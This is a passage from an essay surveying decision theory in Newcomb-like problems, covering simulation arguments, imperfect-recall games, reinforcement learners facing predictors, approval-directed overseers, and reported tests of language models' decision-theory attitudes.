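Neal doubts that anyone could copy a person this well. Quantum physics rules out a perfect duplicate, and nobody knows whether thought depends only on brain features coarse enough to measure. He guesses that a conscious simulation is possible in principle but that, for some people, it would often choose differently from the original. A program on a digital computer and its artificial environment are easy to duplicate exactly, but Neal leaves open whether the advice for people carries over to programs, partly because it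 is unclear whether two identical runs produce two minds or one. If they produce only one, it is hard to say what *p* would measure.

### Whose money the copy wants

The copy will probably cease to exist soon after it chooses, before it can spend any of the money. If it cares only about its own payoff, neither act is worth anything to it. The decision then depends only on the possibility that the agent is the real one, in which case taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one.

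Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who is almost identical to the real agent and, for all they know, might be that agent. He doubts that it is even coherent, because a person changes from minute to minute. Someone who cares only about themselves, and not about people who closely resemble them, would have no reason to care about their own future either.

But many people care about their own future and would not give up much for a duplicate of themselves in another room. Decision theory is supposed to take an agent's desires as given, so if the argument works only for agents that care about their originals, causal decision theory still recommends two-boxing to everyone else.

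The copy needs to care only a little about the real agent, though. If it values a dollar for the real agent at *w* dollars of its own, one-boxing is better when *p* × *w* × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − *p*) × $1,000. With *p* at one half, *w* has to exceed only a tenth of a cent. The difficulty disappears for an agent whose goal doesn't refer to itself, such as a program whose goal is to maximize the money in a certain bank account.

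The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma is a more serious problem for the argument, because both twins are real and each wants only its own money. A causal agent may not know which twin it is, but it prefers to defect either way, so this uncertainty gives it no reason to cooperate. The twins' choices could still match even if they wore hats of different colours so that each knew which one it was. Someone who thinks it absurd to defect against an exact copy will conclude that causal decision theory has a fault that uncertainty about which twin one is doesn't fix. Neal accepts defection in the Prisoners' Dilemma, although his example involves two embezzlers who each know little about how the other decides.

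### How likely the agent is to be the copy

If the predictor certainly runs one simulation, and nothing the agent observes distinguishes the two situations, *p* is one half. *p* is harder to determine if the predictor might not run a simulation. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that tosses a coin. On tails it simulates the agent and fills the box to match, and on heads it fills the box at random, which makes it 75% accurate overall.

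This has the structure of Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle in which experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. "Halfers" say that on waking she should still assign heads a probability of one half. "Thirders" say one third, because on average only a third of awakenings follow heads. A halfer facing the 75% predictor divides the probability of tails equally between the copy and the real agent, which gives *p* = 1/4. A thirder gives *p* = 1/3. Both values are far above 0.001, so both agents take one box.

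The two views can give different advice when the predictor is barely better than chance. Suppose it simulates the agent with probability *s* and otherwise fills the box at random, so its accuracy is (1 + s)/2.

| | Probability of being the copy | Takes one box if s exceeds | Accuracy this requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | s/(1 + s) | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| Halfer | s/2 | about 0.002 | about 0.501 |

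One-boxing becomes the more profitable policy when the predictor's accuracy passes 0.5005, and the thirder switches to it at the same threshold. A causal agent with a halfer's beliefs still takes both boxes at an accuracy of 0.5007, although a policy of one-boxing would earn $400 more on average.

The same arithmetic applies if *s* is the probability the agent assigns to being simulated by a predictor whose method it doesn't know. Neal sets this possibility aside. But a thirder should take one box if *s* is above one in a thousand, so it can follow Neal's advice to two-box against a statistical predictor only if it is extremely confident that the predictor is statistical.

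The agent's observations can also affect *p*. In Transparent Newcomb, an agent that sees a full box might still be the predictor's copy. The copy always sees a full box and the real agent only sometimes does, so a thirder puts *p* at one half or more. Leaving the thousand gains the real agent about $980,000 if the agent is the copy and costs $1,000 if it is real, so the agent takes one box. An agent that sees an empty box takes both, because the predictor never shows the copy an empty box and the agent therefore knows it is real. This is the policy worth $990,010, and an act-level causal agent follows it here without ignoring anything it has observed.

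### One policy, called twice

The simulated decision and the real one together form a game of imperfect recall, in which a player loses information it once had. Decision points that the player can't tell apart make up an *information set*, and its policy has to be the same at all of them. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives simulation as one reason to study these games. Someone might simulate an AI agent to check that it will behave in a trustworthy way, and the real agent generally can't remember what happened in the simulation.

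Let *r* now be the chance that the agent's policy takes one box each time it is called. With one faithful simulation, the box is full with probability *r*, and the real agent takes the extra thousand with probability 1 − *r*. The policy is therefore worth

V(r) = r × $1,000,000 + (1 − r) × $1,000

This rises by $999,000 as *r* goes from 0 to 1, so the best policy is always to take one box. An act-level agent with *p* = 1/2 calculates an advantage of $499,500, half as much. Neal explains that changing the policy changes what happens at both calls, while changing the act changes only one.

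Reasoning about one call at a time may not always agree with the best policy. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) gave an apparent counterexample in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A driver sits in a bar planning his way home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (a payoff of 0), and the second leads home (4). If he misses both, he spends the night at a motel (1). He is absent-minded, so when he reaches an exit he can't tell whether it is the first or the second.

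If he can't randomise, his best plan is to keep driving, for a payoff of 1. But when he reaches an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving seems to be worth (0 + 4)/2 = 2. He wants to change his plan even though he knew all along that he would reach an exit.

Allowing him to randomise doesn't immediately help. If *c* is his chance of continuing at each exit, his plan is worth

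4c(1 − c) + c²

which is highest at *c* = 2/3, with a value of 4/3. Under this plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time. At an exit he should therefore give a probability of 0.6 to its being the first. If he uses this probability to choose a new value of *c* for the rest of the trip, the best value is 1/3, so he again wants to abandon his plan.

That last calculation treats the two exits unequally. If he is at the first exit, the new *c* also applies at the second. If he is at the second, it doesn't apply at the first, where he has already followed the old plan. Piccione and Rubinstein show that the conflict disappears if the driver reconsiders only what to do at the present exit and assumes that he follows the plan at the other. If he continues from the first exit, the plan gives him an average of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. His two acts are then worth

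Exit now: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

Continue now: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

Neither is better, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. This makes the plan ratifiable in act-level causal decision theory.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no paradox, because the driver faces different considerations when he plans than when he acts. Itzhak Gilboa argued in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* that modellers should set up such problems so that nobody passes through the same information set twice.

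### When act-level reasoning finds the best policy

The driver's 0.6 comes from a rule called generalised thirding. The player's probability of being at a given point is the expected number of visits to that point, divided by the expected number of visits to the whole information set. Tewolde and colleagues prove a simple connection between act-level reasoning with these probabilities and the value of the policy. If the policy makes an act slightly more probable, the rate at which the policy's value changes is

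(expected number of calls) × (value of performing that act on this call only)

In the simulated Newcomb problem, the rates for the two acts differ by 2 × $499,500 = $999,000, which is the slope of V(r). So if some single act looks better than what the policy prescribes, the agent can improve the policy by shifting towards that act. The best policy is therefore always ratifiable, as Piccione and Rubinstein had shown. Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2022 that a policy is ratifiable under this rule exactly when no shift towards any act improves it at a positive initial rate.

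But a ratifiable policy need not be the best. Neal considers a predictor that runs three simulations and follows the majority. Each copy randomises independently, taking one box with probability *r*, and so does the real agent. A thirder has a 3/4 chance of being one of the copies. A copy's act changes the forecast only if the other two copies disagree, which happens with probability 2r(1 − r). One-boxing on a single call is therefore worth

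(3/4) × 2r(1 − r) × $1,000,000 − (1/4) × $1,000

more than taking both boxes.

| Chance of one-boxing (r) | Value of the policy | Advantage of one-boxing on one call |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | −$250 |
| 0.5 | $500,500 | $374,750 |
| 0.99983 | $1,000,000.08 | $0 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | −$250 |

The best policy is to take both boxes about once in 6,000 times, which earns eight cents more than always taking one. This policy is ratifiable for an act-level agent, but so is always taking both boxes (the first row of the table). If the agent is certain that it always takes both, no single copy can change the majority, so the agent has no reason to take one box on this call and gets $1,000. Self-locating beliefs lead a causal agent to the million here only if it already expects its copies to take one box often enough.

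The $1,000 policy is at least a local optimum, meaning that small changes make it worse. Tewolde and colleagues show that a ratifiable policy need not be even a local optimum. In one of their games, the player can earn 5 by going left on one call and right on another, but earns nothing by always taking the middle path. Always taking the middle path is ratifiable because no single departure from it earns the 5. Yet a policy of occasionally going left and occasionally going right would do better. Ratifiability does guarantee that the policy satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard first-order test for a maximum under constraints, which points other than maxima can also satisfy.

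Evidential decision theory avoids both problems if the agent combines it with a generalised form of halfing. An evidential agent assumes that whatever it does now, it also does on every other call in the same information set. If there is only one information set, it therefore compares whole policies and accepts only the best. With several, it too can settle on an inferior policy, because it treats its actions in the other sets as fixed.

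Settling for a ratifiable policy has a practical advantage. Finding the best policy in these games is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general method for it, but an agent can search for a ratifiable policy by making small improvements to its current one. Every finite game of this kind has a ratifiable policy. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, prove a corresponding result for games with several players, and Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, study how hard such equilibria are to compute.

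### Predictors that don't simulate

Many predictors would not run a simulation. In one of Neal's examples, the participants come from a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, and the predictor reaches 80% accuracy using something like library records or bowling scores. Nobody in this example could be a simulation, so an act-level agent takes both boxes, and Neal thinks it should.

MacAskill's objection to functional decision theory, that many people's intuitions don't depend on the predictor's method, applies here too. Suppose someone practises with play money before the real choice. The opaque box is full whenever they take only that box and empty whenever they take both, however elaborately they try to trick the predictor. When they face real money, they will probably expect a million from taking one box and a thousand from taking both, without having wondered whether they are a simulation.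 This example is most convincing when the predictor can foresee arbitrary tricks, which is also when Neal would say that it must be simulating them. But it does show that some people one-box for a reason other than the self-location argument.

Cooper and colleagues ask whether an agent could apply the argument to predictors that don't literally simulate it. If something always acts as the agent does, they suggest, perhaps the agent should treat it as a copy. They test the idea on a Prisoner's Dilemma between two sisters, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora decides twice, under a drug that prevents her from forming new memories, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *x*, Theodora cooperates each time with probability

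1/6 + 2x² − (4/3)x³

Theodora would behave exactly this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, copied the majority with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. Two decisions with three simulations each make six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea gives herself a 6/7 chance of being simulated. Her best policy, cooperating about 88% of the time, is ratifiable. Defecting every time is also ratifiable, and so is her worst policy, cooperating about 36% of the time.

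Cooper and colleagues extend this method to any dependence that varies smoothly with the agent's policy, and use a series of approximations for dependence that is merely continuous. They also show that if the dependence can jump, no reasonable theory of self-locating beliefs always makes the best policy ratifiable for a causal agent. They assume that the separate decisions are independent once the policies are fixed. This assumption would fail if an agent and its copy shared a random seed.

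This extension would give a causal agent a reason to cooperate in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, but it has a drawback. When a predictor runs a copy, *p* is the agent's estimate of a fact about where it is. But Theodora needn't be simulating anyone, and a model with three simulations is only one of many that fit her behaviour. If Dorothea believes she is probably a figure in her sister's mind only because this belief makes the best policy ratifiable, she has already judged the policy by its overall results, and the belief gives her no independent reason to follow it.

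## Learning a policy in an environment that reads the policy

The agents discussed so far know the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and usually the causal graph. A reinforcement learning agent instead learns by trial and error. Over many rounds, it acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to earn more. Nobody tells it which decision theory to follow. Whether it ends up taking one box or two depends on how it uses past rewards to update its policy and on what the predictor predicts.

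Most work in the field assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next state of the environment and the agent's reward depend only on the current state and the agent's act. *Value-based* learners estimate how much reward follows each act in each state, and mostly take the act with the highest estimate. *Policy-gradient* learners adjust the policy's probabilities directly, making an act more likely when it has led to more reward than usual. Both kinds must sometimes explore, which means trying acts that don't look best.

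### Newcomblike decision processes

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, drop this assumption because it fails when others know how the agent behaves. Their example is a self-driving car that decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same on both, and careful driving gives better results because it prevents accidents. Once careful cars of this type are common, people learn that the cars avoid risks and start cutting them off. Trips take longer and some of the safety benefit disappears. The daily experiment didn't measure how other drivers respond to a car they know to be careful.

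A *Newcomblike decision process* consists of a set of states S, a set of acts A, a transition function T(s, a, π), a reward function R(s, a, s′, π), and a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight. The only difference from a Markov decision process is that T and R also take the policy π as input. Both functions are defined even for acts that π never takes, so one can calculate what a committed one-boxer would get by taking both boxes.

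Most of the results concern *continuous* processes, in which a small change in the policy makes only a small change in T and R. Bell and colleagues think this is realistic. Even someone with an agent's source code may be unable to read its exact probabilities from the code, but can estimate them by running it repeatedly. Unlike an opponent in game theory, the environment doesn't have to respond rationally to the policy.

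Newcomb's problem needs only one state. Let *r* again be the chance that the agent's policy takes one box, and suppose the predictor runs one copy of it, with its own random numbers, so that the opaque box is full with probability *r*. The average reward for each act is then

q(one-box) = r × $1,000,000

q(two-box) = r × $1,000,000 + $1,000

and the policy as a whole is worth

V(r) = r × q(one-box) + (1 − r) × q(two-box) = $1,000 + r × $999,000

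As before, the best policy is always to one-box.

### The two parts of the slope

By the product rule, the slope of $999,000 has two parts:

dV/dr = [q(one-box) − q(two-box)] + [r × dq(one-box)/dr + (1 − r) × dq(two-box)/dr]

= −$1,000 + $1,000,000

An agent's gain from changing its policy has two parts. The first is what it gains by acting differently while the odds that the box is full stay the same. The second is what it gains because the predictor responds to the change in policy. Act-level causal decision theory counts only the first part, while policy-level causal decision theory counts both.

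A value-based learner compares the average rewards of the two acts, so it picks up the effect of the act but not the effect of its policy on the prediction. If it currently takes one box 90% of the time, its rounds of one-boxing earn $900,000 on average and its rounds of two-boxing earn $901,000. It therefore learns to take both boxes more often. As it does, both averages fall, but two-boxing stays $1,000 ahead.

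The usual policy gradient has the same blind spot. After each round, the learner multiplies its reward by the derivative of the logarithm of the probability of the act it took. With *r* as the adjustable parameter, that derivative is 1/r for one-boxing and −1/(1 − r) for two-boxing, so the average update is

r × (1/r) × q(one-box) + (1 − r) × (−1/(1 − r)) × q(two-box) = q(one-box) − q(two-box) = −$1,000

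In a one-state problem whose rewards don't depend on the policy, the second part of the slope is zero and this estimate is correct. Here the estimate has the wrong sign, so the learner lowers *r* for an estimated gain of $1,000 per unit but actually loses $999,000 per unit.

A search over whole policies avoids the mistake. The learner could keep *r* at 0.9 for many rounds, then at 0.1 for many rounds, and compare its average earnings per round, $900,100 and $100,900. It would move towards one-boxing without having to work out why this earns more. Bell and colleagues mention earlier work on learners that assign values to whole policies and generally settle on the best policy they consider. This works only if the predictor looks at the policy the learner is currently trying. If the predictor keeps using an old copy, the odds of a full box are the same in both trials, and the learner earns more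 with *r* at 0.1.

### Where a value-based learner can settle

The main theorem of Bell and colleagues generalises the Newcomb calculation. The theorem assumes that a learner's probability of taking an act with the highest estimated value approaches one, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. Then, in every state the learner keeps visiting, the policy can converge only to a ratifiable one, under which no other act earns more on average than the acts it takes. The idea of the proof is that if the learner settled on a policy under which some other act earned more, its estimates would eventually reflect this, and it would move away from that policy.

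In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes every time, so a learner of this kind cannot converge to the best policy. In other problems, the theorem allows a good outcome but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose an agent plays a coordination game against an opponent that draws its act from the agent's policy. They earn 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing A is ratifiable, but so are always choosing B and choosing A a third of the time, so a learner that has settled on always choosing B has no reason to switch to always choosing A.

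If the learner stops exploring, only the acts it still takes must earn equal amounts, and the acts it has abandoned may earn more. Any policy that always takes the same act meets this weaker requirement, including one-boxing. So a learner can settle on one-boxing if it stops trying two-boxing before it discovers that two-boxing earns an extra $1,000, but it could get stuck on a bad policy in the same way.

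Bell and colleagues also prove that every continuous process has at least one ratifiable policy, though a discontinuous one may have none. Even when a ratifiable policy exists, a learner may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, where the traveller survives only if Death's book names the other city, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability one half. An *ε-greedy* learner takes the act with the highest estimate except in a small fraction ε of rounds, when it explores. It never mixes evenly, so if it keeps exploring, its policy can't converge. It may still visit the two cities equally often in the long run by favouring one for a while and then the other, but Death will usually predict its destination because Death reads the current policy, which nearly always picks the favoured city.

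A *softmax* learner does mix, giving every act some probability and favouring acts with higher estimates. It gradually lowers a "temperature" that controls how much it randomises. Bell and colleagues tested one on a version of Death in Damascus in which a traveller gets 10 for surviving in either city, 5 if Death finds them in Aleppo, and 0 if Death finds them in Damascus. The only ratifiable policy, and the best, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. In at least 20,000 simulated runs for each cooling schedule, the learner reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

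The *Repellor Problem* shows that even slow cooling can fail. The agent has three acts in a cycle, and each act's reward rises with the probability of the next. The acts also earn a bonus, but only while the policy gives all three a probability above one quarter, and the bonus is larger for acts that the agent takes more often. The only ratifiable policy mixes the three acts equally. Near that mixture, however, whichever act is slightly more likely has the highest reward and becomes more likely still. A slowly cooling softmax learner that keeps exploring therefore has probability zero of converging.

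Bell and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in a more natural game, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays each act with the same probability as the agent. The agent values a win at 1, a draw at 0 and a loss at −10. In five runs, ε-greedy learners cycled among the three acts, and the cycles kept getting longer. These runs fit their conjecture that not even the long-run frequencies of the acts converge, but they haven't proved it.

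### One-boxing without settling

Some value-based learners never settle on a policy, so the theorem doesn't show that every such learner ends up two-boxing. Suppose an ε-greedy learner has been taking one box and earning about $1,000,000 per round. When it explores by taking both, it usually earns $1,001,000. Its estimate for two-boxing eventually overtakes its estimate for one-boxing, so it switches. The predictor reads the new policy and leaves the box empty, and the learner now earns $1,000 per round. It has rarely taken one box since switching, so its estimate for one-boxing is still close to $1,000,000. Its estimate for two-boxing soon drops below that, and it goes back to one-boxing.

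This learner never converges to one-boxing, although it can one-box almost all the time, with brief lapses. But if it starts out taking both boxes, it keeps doing so, because two-boxing reliably earns $1,000 and an occasional round of one-boxing usually earns nothing.

Further theorems limit how often such learners can take each act in the long run, for problems with one state and learners whose policies become nearly deterministic. Any acts that the learner keeps taking a positive fraction of the time must earn the same amount when it plays each constantly. The learner therefore cannot keep mixing one-boxing and two-boxing in this way, because constant one-boxing earns $1,000,000 and constant two-boxing earns $1,000. The theorems do allow it to one-box in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds, since two-boxing looks better while the learner is one-boxing but turns out worse once the learner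 adopts it.

A softmax learner changes its probabilities gradually instead of jumping from one act to the other. Bell and colleagues found that such learners converge in many problems if their temperature is lowered slowly, and in Newcomb's problem a learner that keeps exploring can converge only to two-boxing.

### A predictor that foresees the sampled act

In the calculations above, the predictor knows the probability of each act but not how the agent's random draw will come out. Now suppose it predicts the act itself with 99% accuracy, as a copy of the agent with the same random seed would allow. The average rewards then no longer depend on *r*.

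| What the predictor foresees | Average reward for one-boxing | Average reward for two-boxing | Slope the policy gradient follows | True slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds, r | r × $1,000,000 | r × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | −$1,000 | +$999,000 |
| The act, with 99% accuracy | $990,000 | $11,000 | +$979,000 | +$979,000 |

In this version, the same algorithms that moved towards two-boxing learn to take one box. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary Markov decision process, because the reward depends on the act and not separately on the policy. They consider the first version more realistic for AI systems, which can at least act pseudorandomly while others know the probability of each act.

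Whether these learners count as causal or evidential decision theorists therefore depends on the predictor. They always compare the average rewards that followed each act. If the predictor can't foresee the random draw, the draw works like the coin toss in a randomised experiment, and the difference in averages is the causal effect of the act. If it can, the averages include the correlation between act and forecast, and the learner arrives at the evidential theorist's values.

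Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) ran an experiment of the second kind in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*. An underwater robot has to decide whether to repair a leaking oil well while a partner makes the same decision about another. Repairing costs the robot 2,000 if the partner also repairs and 4,000 if not. Leaving the leak costs 1,000 if the partner repairs and 3,000 if not. Refusing to repair is always 1,000 cheaper for a given choice by the partner, as two-boxing is always $1,000 better for a given forecast. But if the partner's choice matches the robot's with probability *p*, the average payoffs are

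Repair: −2,000p − 4,000(1 − p)

Leave it: −3,000p − 1,000(1 − p)

and repairing is better when *p* exceeds 0.75. Two value-based learners, each trained for 10,000 rounds and averaged over 50 runs, behaved accordingly. They repaired when *p* was high and refused when it was low, and near 0.75 one of them chose more or less at random.

Meyer and colleagues conclude that standard reinforcement learning finds the choice with the highest expected utility, but this result depends on their tying the partner's choice to the robot's act. In their separate Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, where each learner received only its own payoff, both learned not to repair.

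### Environments that simulate the learner

*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) gives the environment more access to the agent than a Newcomblike decision process does. Its *extended environments* receive the agent itself as an input and can run copies of it on histories that never happened. They can respond to what the agent would do in a different present state, as a Newcomblike decision process can, and also to what it would do if its entire past had been different, for example if all its rewards had been zero.

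In one of these environments, Tempting Button, a button appears in a quarter of the rounds. Pushing it earns 1 and leaving it alone costs 1. In the other rounds there is no button, and the agent's act makes no difference. The environment runs a copy of the agent that sees a button, then takes 1 from the agent if the copy pushes it and gives the agent 1 if the copy doesn't. The two simple policies earn, per round,

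Always push: 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.5

Never push: −0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.5

The button corresponds to the full box in Transparent Newcomb. Pushing it always benefits an agent that sees it, but agents that would push it do worse overall.

Alexander and colleagues trained four standard learners for 100,000 steps each and repeated the test with five random seeds.

| Learner | Type | Average reward per round |
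|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Value-based | −0.449 |
| DQN | Value-based, with a neural network | −0.467 |
| A2C | Policy gradient | −0.498 |
| PPO | Policy gradient | −0.242 |

All four lost money, and three of them scored close to −0.5, which is what an agent that always pushes gets. This is some evidence that policy-gradient learners make the same mistake in practice as value-based ones. Bell and colleagues left open whether they do.

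Alexander and colleagues also propose a modification called a *reality check*. Before acting, the agent checks whether it would have taken all the past acts in its history. If not, it repeats its first act from then on. This never alters what the agent does in reality, because its real history always passes the check, but it changes how its copies behave in impossible histories. For example, one environment rewards the agent for acting as it would have if all its past rewards had been zero. An agent that learns from rewards would soon have acted differently in that imaginary past, so a copy with the reality check starts repeating its first act. From then on, the environment rewards the agent for doing the same, which is easy to learn.

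Across 25 environments and their opposites, in which all rewards change sign, the check raised PPO's average score from 0.07 to 0.33 and DQN's from 0.52 to 0.61, with smaller gains for the other two agents. As defined, though, the check should not help with Tempting Button, because the imaginary history there differs from the real one only in what the agent sees now, so the copy's past acts pass. The scores are also a doubtful measure of self-reflection, since a trivial agent that takes the first act it hasn't yet seen punished scored highest, at 0.76. Alexander and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of their collection of environments.

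### How the reward-giver reasons

The rewards so far have been the money in the boxes. A person or a program can also reward an agent by judging its choices, in which case the judge's own decision theory matters. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) analyses an agent that chooses its acts to maximise a score from an overseer. The overseer tries to make the score equal to the expected utility of the outcome. Oesterheld leaves out the learning process and assumes the agent already has a model of its situation.

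If the overseer sees how much money the agent takes home, the score is that amount, whatever the overseer thinks about decision theory, and the agent's own theory determines its choice. If the overseer sees only whether the agent took one box or two, the score depends on the overseer's theory. An evidential overseer scores one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000. A causal overseer who considers a full box as likely as an empty one scores them at $500,000 and $501,000. The agent's act then fixes its score, so causal and evidential agents agree about which act scores higher.

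| What the overseer sees | Overseer's theory | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money | Either | Both boxes | One box |
| The act only | Evidential | One box | One box |
| The act only | Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes |

Once the agent has taken one box, causal and evidential decision theorists agree that it has probably won a million dollars, so $990,000 is the accurate estimate of its winnings. But an overseer who gives accurate scores trains the agent to one-box. If she accepts causal decision theory, she considers two-boxing rational, and to train the agent to do it she has to give scores that she knows are wrong.

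Oesterheld concludes that designers who want the overseer's decision theory to prevail should have her score each act before she learns anything new about its results. This makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning. If she sees both the act and some of its results, the designers need to make sure the agent and the overseer follow the same decision theory.

### Infra-Bayesian agents

Instead of correcting ordinary learners, one can build an agent that evaluates whole policies from the start, as Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) did in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses can't fully describe the world, for instance because the world contains the agent itself. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a probability and averages a policy's results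 across them. An infra-Bayesian agent can also leave some hypotheses without probabilities, and it judges a policy by the one under which that policy does worst.

The agent's basic unit of belief combines a probability distribution μ over histories with a weight λ and an offset *b*. It assigns a reward function *f* the value

λ × E_μ[f] + b

The agent's belief is a set of such units. The agent scores each candidate policy by the lowest value that any unit in the set gives it, and chooses the policy with the highest score. When it observes something, it removes the histories that the observation rules out, but adds to the offset the value those histories would have had. This is meant to keep the observation from changing its ranking of policies, which is also the aim of an updateless theory.

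In their version of Newcomb's problem, the clear box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. A predictor with accuracy α reads the agent's probability of one-boxing, *r*, and forecasts one-boxing with probability r(2α − 1) + (1 − α). A policy is therefore worth

10 × [r(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − r)

and its slope in *r* is 20α − 11. One-boxing is best if α exceeds 0.55. The simulated agent, averaged over 1,000 episodes at each accuracy, took one box above this threshold and both boxes below it.

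The agent one-boxes because it compares policies using a model in which the forecast depends on the policy. A Bayesian agent using the same model would also one-box. The worst-case rule does not affect this result, because Aryal and colleagues give the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it has nothing to learn.

The worst-case rule does matter in the paper's other experiments, where the environment doesn't read the policy. In one, the agent chooses between two slot machines, and in risky worlds the machine that pays more often also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky but a Bayesian agent believed that only 1% were, it suffered that loss in 65% of runs, and its median loss compared with the best policy was 609.6. The infra-Bayesian agent suffered the 1,000 loss in 4% of runs and had a median loss of 9.6, the same as a Bayesian agent with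 correct beliefs. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent lost 39.6 through its caution, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with correct beliefs. These agents handle only small problems with a single state, and no experiment in the paper has the agent learn how a predictor responds to its policy.

### What language models choose

A language model is a learned policy, and anyone who has its weights can run a copy of it. In 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported an informal test in which every model its author tried said it would take one box in Newcomb's problem. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* (2026) informally tested seven newer models and got the same answer. The six that also answered a question about the smoking lesion said they would smoke. One-boxing and smoking together fit functional or policy-level causal decision theory better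 than evidential decision theory.

In the second post, the author also asked whether the models would change their answers if the opaque box held $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to two boxes. With a 99% predictor this is right on any of the theories, since one-boxing is worth about $991 and two-boxing about $1,010. One-boxing is better only if the accuracy exceeds about 99.95%. Grok 4 did a similar calculation and still took one box. The author put each question to each model only a few times, and the answers varied with the wording. In both tests the predictor was fictional, because nobody had run the model beforehand and filled a box.

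DTBench is a more systematic test. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, it has 407 questions about decision theory with objectively correct answers and another 130 about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it recommends one-boxing. Answers to the attitude questions can be hard to interpret. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on a model from Anthropic, discusses a question in which an assistant notices that a programmer's code will produce an agent that follows causal instead of evidential decision theory. Asked four times whether the assistant must warn her, the model answered no each time. This counts as the causal answer, but it could simply reflect a view that assistants have no duty to warn people about such things.

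*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* (2026) describes a direct test of what policy-gradient training does to such attitudes. The experimenters trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the company Moonshot AI, on Prisoner's Dilemmas against another instance of itself. Both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. When the model cooperates with probability *c*, the averages are

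Cooperate: c × 1 − (1 − c) × 1 = 2c − 1

Defect: c × 2 = 2c

Defecting is always worth 1 more than cooperating against an opponent with fixed odds, but the policy as a whole is worth exactly *c*, the probability of cooperating. The true slope in *c* is therefore +1, while the policy gradient follows only the part that holds the opponent's odds fixed, which is −1.

The training graded each answer in a group of 16 answers to the same prompt by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced answers that scored above the group's average. For example, if 12 answers cooperate and 4 defect, each cooperator scores 0.47 and each defector 1.6, while the group averages 0.75. The update then makes defection more likely, although a group of 16 cooperators would average 1. In Oesterheld's terms, this grading works like a causal overseer, because it holds the other answers fixed. If the training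 had instead paired every answer with a copy that made the same choice, cooperators would have scored 1 and defectors 0, and the same algorithm would have reinforced cooperation.

At the start of training, Kimi could reason that it should cooperate because an identical copy would reach the same conclusion. After 70 training steps, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as the correct theory when asked directly. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential to the causal side and 2 moved the other way. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a twin, it answered yes in 18 of 20 samples, up from none. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory as their preferred theory in all 100 samples.

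The change in Kimi's abstract opinions is more surprising than the defection, which follows from the arithmetic. It suggests that a company could unintentionally shift a model's views on decision theory by training it against copies of itself. But the experimenters chose a setup that would show the effect with few resources, and they think it very unlikely that companies train models on games this close to the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. In more varied training the pressure may be much weaker, and further training for the desired attitudes might easily override it.

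## World models that contain the agent's own policy

Most of the learners described so far adjusted their policies to past rewards without a model of their situation. An agent that plans ahead needs such a model, and it can learn one from a record of acts and observations. A *joint model* predicts the agent's own acts together with its observations, so it also describes the agent's policy. A language model is one example, since it can continue a transcript that contains both a user's messages and its own replies. But the record doesn't mark where the agent ends and the rest of the world begins, and causal decision theory can't recommend anything without that boundary.

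### What a record of acts and boxes leaves open

Suppose an agent has a long record of others who faced Newcomb's problem. Half of them took one box, half took both, and the forecast matched the act 99% of the time in each group. At least three causal graphs fit this record:

In the causal graph with Z → Π → D and Z → P, a trait Z, such as upbringing, determines the agent's policy Π, which leads to the decision D. The predictor bases the prediction P only on the trait.

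Π → D and Π → P: the predictor runs a copy of the policy.

Π → D → P: the predictor secretly watches the act before filling the box.

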